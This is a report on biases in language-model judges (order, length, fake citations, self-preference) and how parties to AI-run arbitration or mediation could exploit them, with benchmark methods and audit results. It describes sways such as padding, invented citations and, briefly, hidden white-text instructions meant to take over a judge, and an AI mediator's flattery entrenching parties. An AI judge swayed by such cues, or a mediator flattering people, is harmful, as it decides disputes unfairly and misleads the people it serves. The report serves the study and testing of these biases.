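# Position, length, authority and self-preference biases in language-model judges, and what a party to a dispute can gain from them

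## Language-model judges and the parties who write for them

A language-model judge is a language model asked to decide which of two or more texts is better, or which party to a dispute should win. Chatbot developers began using these judges around 2023 to compare chatbots, because a model can read thousands of answers at a fraction of the cost of human raters. Arbitration bodies and legal researchers now apply language models to the submissions of parties in conflict. A judge's verdict can depend on features unrelated to merit, such as which text came first in the prompt or which one is longer. Four of these effects are position bias, verbosity bias, authority bias and self-preference. They distort measurements when developers compare chatbots, and they can decide who wins a dispute, so a party who knows about them can write its submissions to exploit them.

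### What the judge reads

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the two main ways of using a judge. In pairwise judging, the model sees both texts and picks one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. In single-answer grading, it sees one text and gives it a score, from 1 to 10 in the paper's prompt, and the operator compares the scores afterwards. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, which is a problem when ranking dozens of chatbots but not when judging a dispute between two parties. Separate scores can miss small differences between texts, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the operator changes the judge model.

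With GPT-4, the strongest judge in the study, the two methods agreed on 97% of first-round comparisons when the researchers left out ties. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, agreement fell to 70%. So the choice of method matters mostly where one of them finds no clear winner, which is likeliest in a close case, meaning one in which the two submissions are of nearly equal merit. (Zheng and colleagues also tried giving the judge a reference solution, which helped with mathematics. A contested case has no answer key to supply.)

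A pairwise prompt usually has four parts:

- an instruction that sets the task and the standard of judgment;
- the question, or the facts of the case;
- the two submissions, one after the other;
- the required form of the verdict, so that a program can read it.

In the chatbot version, the judge must compare the two answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a brief explanation, and then print a code for the first answer, the second answer or a tie. The prompt also includes an instruction not to let order or length influence the decision, but Zheng and colleagues still found position bias.

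*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used a language model to judge legal appeals. The judge received the facts of a case, the central legal question and one argument for each side. It had to reason step by step about how a US, English or Irish court should decide, then write only the winning party's name on the last line, which was recorded as the outcome. The researchers noticed that this name occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it, so a clear verdict does not always reflect the judge's analysis.

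The legal prompt also requires the judge to pick a winner, whereas a chatbot judge can declare a tie when it finds two answers equally good. Irrelevant features can therefore influence the outcome most in close cases, where the merits give little reason to choose either side.

### Arbitrator, assistant and mediator

A language model can act as an arbitrator, an assistant or a mediator in a dispute. An arbitrator makes a decision that binds the parties. An assistant recommends or drafts a decision, but a human decides. A mediator proposes terms or helps the parties find them, and nothing is binding until both sides accept. The same bias can lead an arbitrator to pick the wrong winner, an assistant to write a slanted draft that a careful human may correct, or a mediator to start with a proposal closer to what one side wanted.

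The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body that has administered private dispute resolution since 1926, runs a tool called the AI Arbitrator. It announced the tool on 17 September 2025 in *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (the ICDR is its international division). The association trained the tool on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. On 3 November 2025 it opened the tool to two-party construction disputes without a live hearing, provided both parties opt in (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*).

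Despite its name, the tool assists a human arbitrator. According to the association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, the parties first submit position statements, evidence and legal authority. The tool summarises these, and the parties check the summaries and comment on them. It then analyses the key issues for the arbitrator, who edits the analysis and gives feedback. Finally, the tool drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and issues.

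In this procedure, the parties see only the final award, not the analysis of the key issues or the draft award, so a party can object that the draft relied on a worthless citation only if the published reasons show it. The system also summarizes the original submissions before the decision, and both parties check the summaries. Zheng and colleagues' judges read the competing texts directly, so it is unclear how much of the effect of padding, for example, would remain after a checked summary.

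Mediation has been studied experimentally for longer, but it is less structured. Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef (2023) built LLMediator, a platform on which GPT-4 could draft messages for a human mediator to edit and send. In a more experimental mode, GPT-4 wrote to the parties itself. Their prompt told the model to remain neutral and seek an amicable settlement acceptable to both sides. They thought the autonomous mode might suit disputes too small to justify paying for a human mediator, but called for considerable further study before it was deployed.

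### The four biases and their origin in chatbot evaluation

Position bias is a tendency to favour a text because it comes first or second. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred whichever came first, each time on the ground that it was more detailed.

Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour the longer text when the extra length adds nothing. The same researchers took an answer that listed two processes in molecular biology and had the list repeated in different words. Two of their three judges preferred the padded version.

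Authority bias is a tendency to favour a text because it includes a citation, quotation or credential, even if it is fake or irrelevant. For example, a roofer might argue that a four-week delay was normal and cite an industry standard. If the standard does not exist, or is about gutters, citing it does not improve the argument, but a judge with authority bias still gives the argument more weight.

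Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or its model family more than the text's quality warrants. If the roofer's customer has a chatbot write her statement, and the chatbot happens to be from the judge's model family, she may gain an advantage over the roofer even if he made equally good points in his own words.

Zheng and colleagues named position and verbosity bias as limitations of language-model judges. They borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology to describe self-preference, but had too little data to establish that it existed. They did not list authority bias.

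"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested whether a language model could stand in for human raters of chatbots. It compared language-model judges' verdicts on six models' answers to 80 questions with the verdicts of 58 people, mostly graduate students. It also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. On the 80 questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 85% of first-round comparisons without ties, while the human raters agreed with each other on 81%.

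The study's result is less reassuring for disputes. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters about 70% of the time when the two chatbots were similar in strength, rising to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. A high average can therefore hide weaker performance on close cases, where a bias has most effect. The study also didn't include anyone trying to win. The chatbots answered a user's question without being told to defeat a rival, and the researchers added the padding themselves to test the judges.

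### What changes when the authors have a stake

A cue is a feature of a submission or of the prompt that should not affect the verdict. Among chatbot answers, cues mostly arise by accident. For example, one system tends to write longer answers than another, and sometimes the longer answer does contain more. A party to a dispute can choose the length, citations and style of its submission to sway the judge, and the party with the weaker case has the most reason to do so. A bias that looked harmless when these differences were accidental may matter more when people create them on purpose.

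Errors are also harder to average out in a dispute. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that an evaluator with many comparisons can assign positions at random and still get the right result on average. A party with one case gets one verdict, and a loss caused by position bias is not offset when a later litigant gets the better position.

A model's verdict cannot always be checked against a correct answer. Suttle and Lillis chose appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, because competent lawyers disagree on these questions. If an irrelevant feature changes the model's verdict in such a case, the verdict will still look defensible.

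Making the judge immune to what the parties write would not solve the problem, because the right to a hearing presupposes that argument can change the outcome. Suttle and Lillis describe the difficulty as being persuadable but not unduly so. A judge should be moved by a real precedent on the point in dispute but not by an invented one, and should credit an extra paragraph only if it makes a new point. Distinguishing an argument from a cue therefore requires assessing the content, not the word count or the number of citations alone.

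A disputant, in this report, is a party who wants to win and whose submission the judge reads. The disputant considered here makes only one submission, cannot test drafts on any judge, and cannot hide instructions to the model. Hidden instructions, such as white text on a white page ordering the model to rule for the writer, are attempts to take control of the judge rather than influence its assessment, and they call for different defences. The ban on testing excludes a party who tries hundreds of drafts and keeps the one that scores best, which may do so for reasons nobody understands. These restrictions leave the disputant with roughly the options an ordinary litigant would have after reading about the biases.

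A disputant can use cues such as padding and citations in a single submission, without testing. The disputant can also have a chatbot write the statement, but has to guess which model family the judge comes from. Disputants usually can't use position, because the operator decides the order in which the prompt presents the two sides. In the American Arbitration Association's procedure, as the National Law Review described it in *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the claimant files first and the respondent answers. If an operator kept that order in a pairwise prompt, position bias would favour or harm claimants as a class, even if no one tried to exploit it.

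The ban on test runs is a simplification, because some real parties can do them. On 4 March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. One party uploads material for both sides and receives a simulated, non-binding decision with no human arbitrator involved, according to the *Resolution Simulator* page. The association lists "testing strategies" among the uses, and a party with a simulator can do at least as well as one without. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, advises parties to organise their submissions "with AI readability in mind" and mentions the simulator for trying out approaches. The clear headings and concise statements it recommends also help human readers, but lawyers are already thinking of the machine as an audience.

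### Where the evidence comes from

Most measurements of the four biases come from comparisons of chatbot answers, and fewer come from legal arguments. As recently as 2026, Suttle and Lillis wrote that existing work on persuasion and language models had not addressed legal questions. Two chatbot answers are separate attempts to help the same user, while opposing parties in a legal dispute try to persuade the judge of opposite conclusions on the same facts. A percentage measured on chatbot answers is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the bias in legal disputes.

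A search of preprints found no experiment that varies order, length, citations or model style and then checks whether a language-model mediator's proposals move towards one party. Because a mediator gives no verdict that could change from one side to the other, such an experiment would have to measure how the proposed terms divide what the parties want.

The existing studies do not test for these biases. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had people play the seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey, with a language model as the buyer. They found that an AI mediator reduced negative emotion better than novice human mediators did. They also recorded how many points each side gained, the sort of outcome a test for bias would need, but they did not manipulate any of the four cues. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for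 Legal Research* (2025), simulated disputants reported whether they accepted the final proposal and how satisfied they were. A party can accept, and be satisfied with, terms that a bias has made worse, so neither measure would reveal the bias.

The most closely related finding concerns flattery. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared AI and human mediators in conversations that prepared people for a negotiation. The AI's messages contained affirming content 36.6% of the time, against 18.9% for the humans. Afterwards, participants who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important on average, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of entrenchment and rewrote the prompts to add more friction. This bias favours whoever is in the conversation, and the finding doesn't show which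 party would gain if both sent written statements. *ProMediate* (2025), which presents a framework for testing AI mediators in multi-party negotiations, warns that demographic bias could lead a mediator to prefer some participants over others, but leaves its detection to future work.

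## How to measure what a cue does to a verdict

A tester has to change one feature of the case, keep everything else fixed and compare the verdicts over many cases. A single verdict cannot show a bias. If the judge finds for a roofer who cited an industry standard, the citation may have influenced the verdict, or the roofer may have had the better argument.

### The four steps and the rates they give

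1. Choose pairs of texts, and settle beforehand which text in each pair is better.
2. Send each pair to the judge and record the verdict.
3. Add one cue to one of the texts, such as padding or an invented citation, and record the verdict again. To test for position bias, swap the two texts instead.
4. Send the original prompt a second time, unchanged, and record that verdict too.

The fourth step, repetition, is easy to leave out. Language models choose their words partly at random (the operator sets how much with a parameter called temperature), so a judge can return different verdicts on the same prompt. Without repetition, a tester would count this variation as an effect of the cue.

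Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built these steps into a benchmark called CALM, short for Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases. Write $y_i$ for the first verdict on pair $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the verdict with the cue and $y'_i$ for the verdict on repetition. Over $N$ pairs, the robustness rate (RR) and the consistency rate (CR) are

$$RR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(\hat{y}_i = y_i), \qquad CR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(y'_i = y_i),$$

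where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the two verdicts agree and 0 if they differ. The flip rate is $1 - RR$, the share of verdicts that change when only the cue changes. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran CALM on newer models in October 2026 and added the excess, $E = CR - RR$. It is the flip rate with the cue minus the flip rate on plain repetition.

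In an invented example, a judge reads 100 pairs of texts and picks the better text in 80 of them. When the tester runs the same prompts again, 4 verdicts change. When the tester adds a false citation to the worse text in each pair, 13 verdicts change, 10 of them from the better text to the worse and 3 the other way.

| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency rate | verdicts that stay the same on repetition | 96% |
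| Robustness rate | verdicts that stay the same with the cue | 87% |
| Flip rate | verdicts that change with the cue | 13% |
| Excess | consistency rate minus robustness rate | 9 points |
| Accuracy before | verdicts for the better text, without the cue | 80% |
| Accuracy after | verdicts for the better text, with the cue | 73% |

Subtracting the rate at which verdicts change without the cue can matter a great deal. In CALM's results, GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.4% of its verdicts when nothing in the prompt had changed, and 14.2% when the prompt named the models that wrote the answers. The 14.2% is therefore not evidence that the names biased its verdicts.

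The excess slightly understates the effect of a cue, because a verdict that both the cue and chance reverse ends up unchanged. If the cue alone would change a share $q$ of verdicts and chance alone a share $r$, and the two act independently, then $E = q(1 - 2r)$. In the example, $r$ is 0.04 and $E$ is 0.09, so $q$ is about 0.098, nearly 10 verdicts rather than 9. For a judge that changes one verdict in ten by chance, the excess is a fifth smaller than the effect. Lukassen and colleagues do not correct for this, because chance and the cue probably both change verdicts most often in close cases, so they are not independent and the formula does not hold. They show that the excess never overstates the effect, provided chance changes verdicts on the altered prompts as often as on the repeated ones. That condition fails if the cue turns a clear case into a close one.

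Comparing accuracy before and after the cue is added shows the net change in wrong verdicts. (The 2024 version of CALM called the two figures "original" and "hacked" accuracy, and defined them only for its test on step-by-step reasoning.) This comparison misses changes that cancel out. If the citation had moved 6 verdicts to the worse text and 6 to the better, accuracy would have stayed at 80%, although 12 parties would have received a different result.

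### Flip rate and lean

Someone who wants to exploit a cue needs to know which way it pushes verdicts, and the flip rate does not show this. For the order of the texts, the lean gives the direction. It is the share of verdicts that go to whichever text comes first, counted over both orders, minus 50%.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of texts in both orders, which makes 200 verdicts. In 50 pairs it picks the same text both times. In 25 it picks whichever text comes first, and in the other 25 whichever comes second. Swapping the texts changes the winner in half the pairs, but the text shown first wins 100 of the 200 verdicts, so the lean is zero. If the judge instead picked the text shown first in all 50 unstable pairs, the flip rate would still be 50%, but the text shown first would win 150 of the 200 verdicts, a lean of 25 points.

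With the second judge, a party that could choose its place would gain by going first. With the first judge, going first helps in a quarter of the cases and hurts in another quarter. A party with no trial runs can't tell which kind of case it has, so it can't use the order to its advantage. The first judge is still unfair, because the outcome of half the cases depends on the order, which is irrelevant.

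Both patterns occur in real models. Perplexity Decider is a typed decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Vendors offer such models as cheaper judges. In the October 2026 rerun, Perplexity Decider reversed 8% of its verdicts when the two texts were swapped, with no net shift towards either position. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from CALM's original set, reversed 41%, nearly all in favour of whichever text came first.

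A judge that tossed a coin would also split 50:50 and reverse half its verdicts when the order was swapped. But it would reverse just as many when the same order was repeated, so its excess reversal rate from swapping would be zero.

For cues other than order, the equivalent of the lean is the change in the share of verdicts won by the text that carries the cue. In the citation example above, the worse text went from 20 wins to 27, so a party that adds such a citation to the weaker case can expect to gain 7 points. The flip rate (13 points) and the excess (9 points) both overstate this gain.

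### Why the cue has to go on both texts

Some judges favor a text that carries a given cue, and others penalize it. A favored cue can lead to a wrong verdict when it is on the worse text, and a penalized cue can do so when it is on the better text. A tester who tries only one placement will miss one of these errors.

The same bias against padding can raise or lower a judge's accuracy, depending on which text the tester pads. Suppose a judge picks the better text in 80 of 100 pairs, and padding a text makes it lose a quarter of the verdicts it would otherwise win. If the tester pads the worse text, which had won 20 times, 5 verdicts change, all to the right answer. Accuracy rises to 85%, and the judge looks almost immune to padding or even improved by it. If the tester pads the better text, 20 verdicts change and accuracy falls to 60%.

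Emotional tone shows the same asymmetry. CALM includes versions of each answer rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. In the rerun, the typical language-model judge of 2026 was 97% accurate on the original pairs, 99% accurate when the worse answer had the emotional tone, and 30% accurate when the better answer had it.

CALM added emotional tone to each answer in turn, but it padded only the worse answer, and its published example of a false citation also attaches the citation to the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues added tests with padding and citations on the better answer. A claimed majority ("90% of people believe that Assistant B is better") needs to be tested in support of only one answer, since it can hardly count against the answer it supports.

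### The design of CALM and of its October 2026 rerun

CALM covers twelve biases, including position, verbosity, authority and self-preference. Ye and colleagues tested six models current in 2024: ChatGPT, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude-3.5, GLM-4 and Qwen2. The tests discussed here use pairs from two sets.

The first set has about 500 questions in mathematics and science. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers to each, one less clear than the other. For a question about the price of a pen, the clearer answer subtracts a dollar from the price of a magazine in plain sentences, and the less clear one reaches the same result with "boom, you got the mag price". The second set, the alignment set, has 439 questions on subjects from programming to role play, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They come from public collections that developers use to train chatbots towards people's preferences.

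The two sets differ in difficulty. In the rerun, the 2026 language-model judges picked the better answer on 94 to 98% of the original science and mathematics prompts, but on only 72 to 80% of the alignment prompts. Some of the apparent errors on the alignment prompts may not be errors, because a rejected answer can be as good as the preferred one. Ye and colleagues found stronger effects in the alignment set and suggested that a bias has more influence when the answers are closer in quality.

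The choice of test questions affects how far CALM's results apply to disputes. CALM tests order and citations on the alignment set, but it tests padding on easier questions, where one answer is plainly clearer than the other. A small padding effect on those questions doesn't show that the effect would be small in a close case. Any difference between the padding and citation results could also come from the difference in questions.

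The rerun sent each judge 15,195 requests: 972 original prompts, each sent twice, and 13,251 altered prompts. Seven of the fifteen judges were language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o came from CALM's original list, and the other five were 2026 models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The remaining eight judges were typed decision models, most of which are language models that developers have retrained to output probabilities. Two of the eight, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, so the researchers could compare them with it.

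| Altered feature | Pairs | Where the cue sits | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 439 | the answers swap places | 439 |
| Padding | 500 | worse answer, then better answer | 1,000 |
| Invented citation (book, web address or quotation) | 150 | worse answer, then better answer | 900 |
| Claimed majority of 60, 70, 80 or 90% | 439 | in favour of the worse answer | 1,756 |
| Emotional tone | 150 | each answer in turn | 1,193 |

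The remaining 7,963 altered prompts contain broken reasoning, famous model names, irrelevant remarks about food, and notes about an assistant's identity. The identity notes account for 5,268 of these. Order, padding and citations together account for 2,339 prompts, less than a fifth of the total. The citation tests use only 150 pairs, so their margins of error are wide. Each test changes one feature at a time, so neither study measured whether the effects add up when a disputant both pads a statement and adds a false citation.

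As a control for the identity notes, Lukassen and colleagues also added a note that one assistant identified as a "software engineer", which should not affect the verdict. Among the typed decision models, this note changed about as many verdicts as the notes naming a minority group did, so the effect came from adding a note rather than from its content. Someone testing a judge for disputes could control for citations in the same way, by adding an equally long bracket that cites nothing.

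Every judge in the rerun received much the same instruction as Zheng and colleagues' judges, including the warning to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. The rerun therefore measured the effects of order and length on judges who had been warned about them. The prompt contained no warning about citations or tone, so comparing the cues directly is slightly unfair to the judges on citations.

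Typed decision models allow a finer measurement, because a cue can move a probability without changing the verdict. If $p_i$ is the probability of the text that will carry the cue and $\hat{p}_i$ its probability once the cue is there, the mean shift is

$$\Delta p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - p_i).$$

A positive value means the model favors answers with the cue. The probabilities also show which verdicts are most likely to change. In most of the tests, 30% of verdicts with an initial probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. A tester should therefore report close cases separately. Emotional tone and citations on the better answer were exceptions and reversed even confident verdicts.

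Self-preference needs a different design because a tester can't add authorship to a text the way one adds a citation. In CALM, each model scored answers one at a time, without being told who wrote them. The conference version of the study, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), divides the score a judge gives its own answer by the score other models give that answer, then subtracts 1. GPT-4o gave its own answers an average of 7.01, while the other models gave them 6.48, an error of 8.2%. A judge that scored everyone generously would produce the same figure, so the measure cannot separate self-preference from leniency. The 2024 version also ignored the sign of the error, so ChatGPT had an error of 8.9% even though it scored its own answers lower than the other models did. The rerun did not test self-preference because typed decision models don't write answers.

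### How a test can mislead

In CALM's released data, the better answer always comes first, and the researchers do not report shuffling the answers before testing. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore score 100% for accuracy, and no citation added to the second answer could change its verdict. It would look accurate and robust in every test except the one that swaps the answers' order. Lukassen and colleagues put the better answer first in half of the pairs, so such a judge would score only 50%.

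Three of the typed decision models always return the first option when they give both answers the same probability. The rerun discarded these ties because counting them as verdicts would make an undecided model seem to prefer the first position.

A highly repeatable judge can still be unfair. One that always picks the longer text, for example, will return the same verdict every time. Six of the eight typed decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on the alignment prompts, against 91 to 98% for the 2026 language models. The typical typed decision model had a higher robustness rate than the typical 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests, but it was more robust in only three when judged by the excess. Temperature settings can cause part of such a difference, since a lower temperature usually makes verdicts more repeatable without making them fairer. Ye and colleagues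 used a temperature of 0.7, whereas the rerun used 0 wherever the provider allowed it.

Random variation in verdicts can also hide a bias. Solar Decide showed the fewest biases of the typed decision models, but it changed about one verdict in ten when cases were repeated. This made the margins of error so wide that seven of its twelve results were inconclusive. Finding few biases in such a judge is therefore weak evidence that it has few. Parties also have reason to object to a judge that changes its verdict by chance.

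Machine-written test texts cause a further problem. Most of the citations in CALM's released file belong to other questions, apparently because they were mixed up after GPT-4-Turbo wrote them. Lukassen and colleagues had new ones written, but some are implausible, such as a quotation from Nelson Mandela supporting an answer about a bird leaving its nest. A judge that marks an answer down for such a citation may be showing sound judgment, and only a test with real citations could settle the question. The emotional rewrites raise a similar doubt. In the science and mathematics set, the better answer is better because it is clearer, and an angry or fearful tone can reduce that clarity.

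*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how a programming error produced a large, spurious gap in a judge's accuracy between two languages. Ballı paired correct answers with false ones written by a language model, in Turkish and English, and asked three judges to pick the correct answer. One judge, GLM, was right about 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English. The 32-point gap held when he increased the number of pairs from 50 to 500, and a further experiment with a different model writing the answers seemed to confirm it. The cause was a length limit meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts, which the program also applied to the writing model, cutting off its false answers after a few words. The gap disappeared when he corrected the limit.

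His statistical checks all missed the fault because they used only the verdicts. He found it by reading the texts, and now recommends reading 15 to 20 for each condition before calculating anything. Cues that a program adds by a fixed rule are easier to check. In a small trial, Ballı had a program change the first number in each of 50 sentences, except for 20 that it skipped on purpose. A simple comparison of the old and new sentences caught all 20. A tester can check a swap or a standard citation the same way, but padding and changes of tone still need a human reader.

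Finally, a study must define how large an effect has to be to count as a bias. Statistical significance alone is too lenient for a very consistent judge, because even a handful of changed verdicts will be significant. Of 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test, 81 showed a significant excess. Lukassen and colleagues therefore call an effect a bias only when the whole 95% interval of the excess, the range of values compatible with the data, lies above 5 points, a standard that 43 of the 88 combinations met.

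The 5-point limit is a judgment call, and the number of biases found depends on it. The typical 2026 language-model judge was biased in six of the twelve tests with a limit of 2 points, in four with 5 points and in three with 10. The classification also depends on the interval. Gemini 3.8 Flash had an excess of 9 points for citations on the worse answer, but the result counted as unclear because the interval ran from 2 to 15.

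Someone who runs a dispute procedure may want a stricter limit than a chatbot developer would. A cue with an excess of 4 percentage points would not count as a bias under the benchmark, but it would change about 40 outcomes if it appeared in each of 1,000 disputes.

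## The order of the two submissions

Position bias is the easiest of the four biases to test, because the tester only has to swap the two texts. In 2023, language-model judges often chose whichever text came first. The leading language models of 2026 change few verdicts when the texts are swapped, but typed decision models still change many. A party can only occasionally exploit this bias, because parties rarely choose the order and some models favour the first text while others favour the second. Position bias is therefore mainly a problem for whoever runs the dispute procedure.

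### The swap test of 2023

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 questions in their MT-Bench set twice. They showed the resulting pairs of very similar answers to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Same result in both orders | Favoured the first text | Favoured the second text | Unusable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
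| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three judges, but its verdict still changed on 35% of the pairs when the order was swapped, and in most of those it favoured the first text. If the judges chose the same position both times whenever their verdict changed, the lean towards the first text was 12.5 percentage points for GPT-4, 24 for GPT-3.5 and 37.5 for Claude-v1.

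These figures describe very close cases. Even people sometimes could not tell the two answers apart, and the position bias was weaker in some of the researchers' other comparisons. The judges were also allowed to declare a tie, which is not an option for a judge that must name a winner.

The prompt called the texts "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", so a preference for the first text could have been a preference for the name. To check, Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants. Claude-v1 then favoured the first text in only 11.2% of the pairs and the second in 28.7%, which suggests that much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's results hardly changed.

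The larger studies since then have swapped the texts but kept the labels in place, so their results may include some preference for the label "A". In a dispute, the texts are more likely to be labelled "claimant" and "respondent". A judge could favour one of those labels regardless of order, and a swap test would not detect this if the labels moved with the texts.

### Why close cases are the most exposed

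In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The questions came from MT-Bench and DevBench, a software development benchmark. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet picked the same winner in both orders for 82% of pairs, the highest share, while Claude-3-Haiku and Gemini-1.0-pro did so for 57%, the lowest. Chance did not explain the inconsistency between orders, because when the researchers repeated some prompts unchanged, most judges gave the same verdict at least 85% of the time, and the best ones more than 95%.

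The judges were least consistent when the two texts were of similar quality. Shi and colleagues measured the difference in quality by how far one model's win rate against the other was from 50%. Consistency plotted against win rate formed a U-shaped curve with its lowest point near 50%.

Part of this curve follows from the way they calculated it. They took the win rates from the judges' own verdicts and counted every inconsistent pair as half a win for each side. If a judge gives $W$ consistent wins and $L$ consistent losses over $n$ pairs, the quality gap works out as

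$$\delta_q = \frac{|W - L|}{2n}.$$

$W + L$ can't exceed the number of consistent pairs, so the gap can be large only if the judge is consistent. A judge that changed its verdict on every swap would produce a gap of zero, even if one text were far better.

Other evidence that does not have this problem supports the finding. Li and colleagues (2026), whom Lukassen and colleagues cite, swapped the order of the answers in pairs judged by Jev, a typed decision model from the company TypeSafe. The swap changed 46% of the verdicts that Jev had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 it had given with a probability of 0.9 or more.

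Shi and colleagues found almost no relation between position bias and the length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt. But their texts were chatbot answers, so the result may not extend to a judge reading two submissions of a hundred pages each.

They also tested four judges on three texts at once, as might happen when several people claim the same money. GPT-3.5-Turbo picked the same winner in all three orders only 34% of the time, compared with 70% for pairs, while GPT-4o's rate fell only from 76% to 68%. Some drop is expected because picking the same winner in three orders is harder than in two.

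### The 2026 audit of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models from nine providers and collected about 541,000 verdicts in March and April 2026. They used three sets of questions:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that human experts had judged;
- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs in mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis, where the labels record which answer is correct;
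- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

The audit had three parts. The first compared the judges' verdicts with the labels. The second ran each prompt three to five times in both orders to measure how often verdicts changed when the prompt was repeated and when the order was swapped. The third used only MT-Bench and measured position bias and the effect of length. All judges ran at temperature 0.

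The measure of position bias was $|P(A\ \text{wins}) - 0.5|$, where A is the text shown first. It gives the size of the bias but not its direction, so a value of 0.083 could mean that the first text won either 58.3% or 41.7% of the verdicts.

| Judge | Lean, either direction | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Test–retest, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | – | – | – |
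| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.958 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.121 | 0.917 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.074 | 0.146 | 0.960 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.137 | 0.196 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 0.041 | 0.085 | 0.946 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 | 0.888 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.037 | 0.052 | 0.115 | 0.947 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.977 |
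| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.123 | 0.164 | 0.935 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.380 | 0.959 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.050 | – | – | – |
| GLM-5 | 0.052 | 0.096 | 0.227 | 0.934 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.053 | 0.078 | 0.181 | 0.955 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 | 0.954 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.058 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.932 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.088 | 0.188 | 0.916 |
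| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.992 |

(Test–retest reliability is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. It equals 1 when a judge always repeats its verdicts. Dashes mark judges that took no part in the repetition tests.)

Norman and colleagues conclude that leading models generally have less position bias than small or cheap ones, but GPT-5.4's lean is six times GPT-5.4-mini's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is larger than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's. So an operator can't judge a model's position bias by its price or release date. The differences between the first few rows mean little, because chance alone could move a lean by about 0.003 in a test of this size, and the audit gives no margins of error.

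The leans also don't fit the flip rates. When a judge must name a winner, each unstable pair adds at most one extra verdict out of two to the favoured place, so the lean can't exceed half the flip rate. The reported lean is above that limit for nine of the seventeen judges with both figures. Qwen 3 8B, for example, has a flip rate of 0.189, so its lean should be at most 0.095, but the reported lean is 0.192.

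Ties may be the reason. MT-Bench allows them, and the definition of the measure does not say how they count. If a tie counts as a non-win for the first text, a judge that often declares ties will seem to have a lean even if it favours neither position. The two figures also come from separate runs. The flip rates are the safer evidence until someone recalculates the leans without ties.

The flip rates were higher on the harder questions. The median rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, and the rate rose for thirteen of the seventeen judges. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 0.127 to 0.380. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, had lower flip rates there than on MT-Bench, changing only about 2% of their verdicts.

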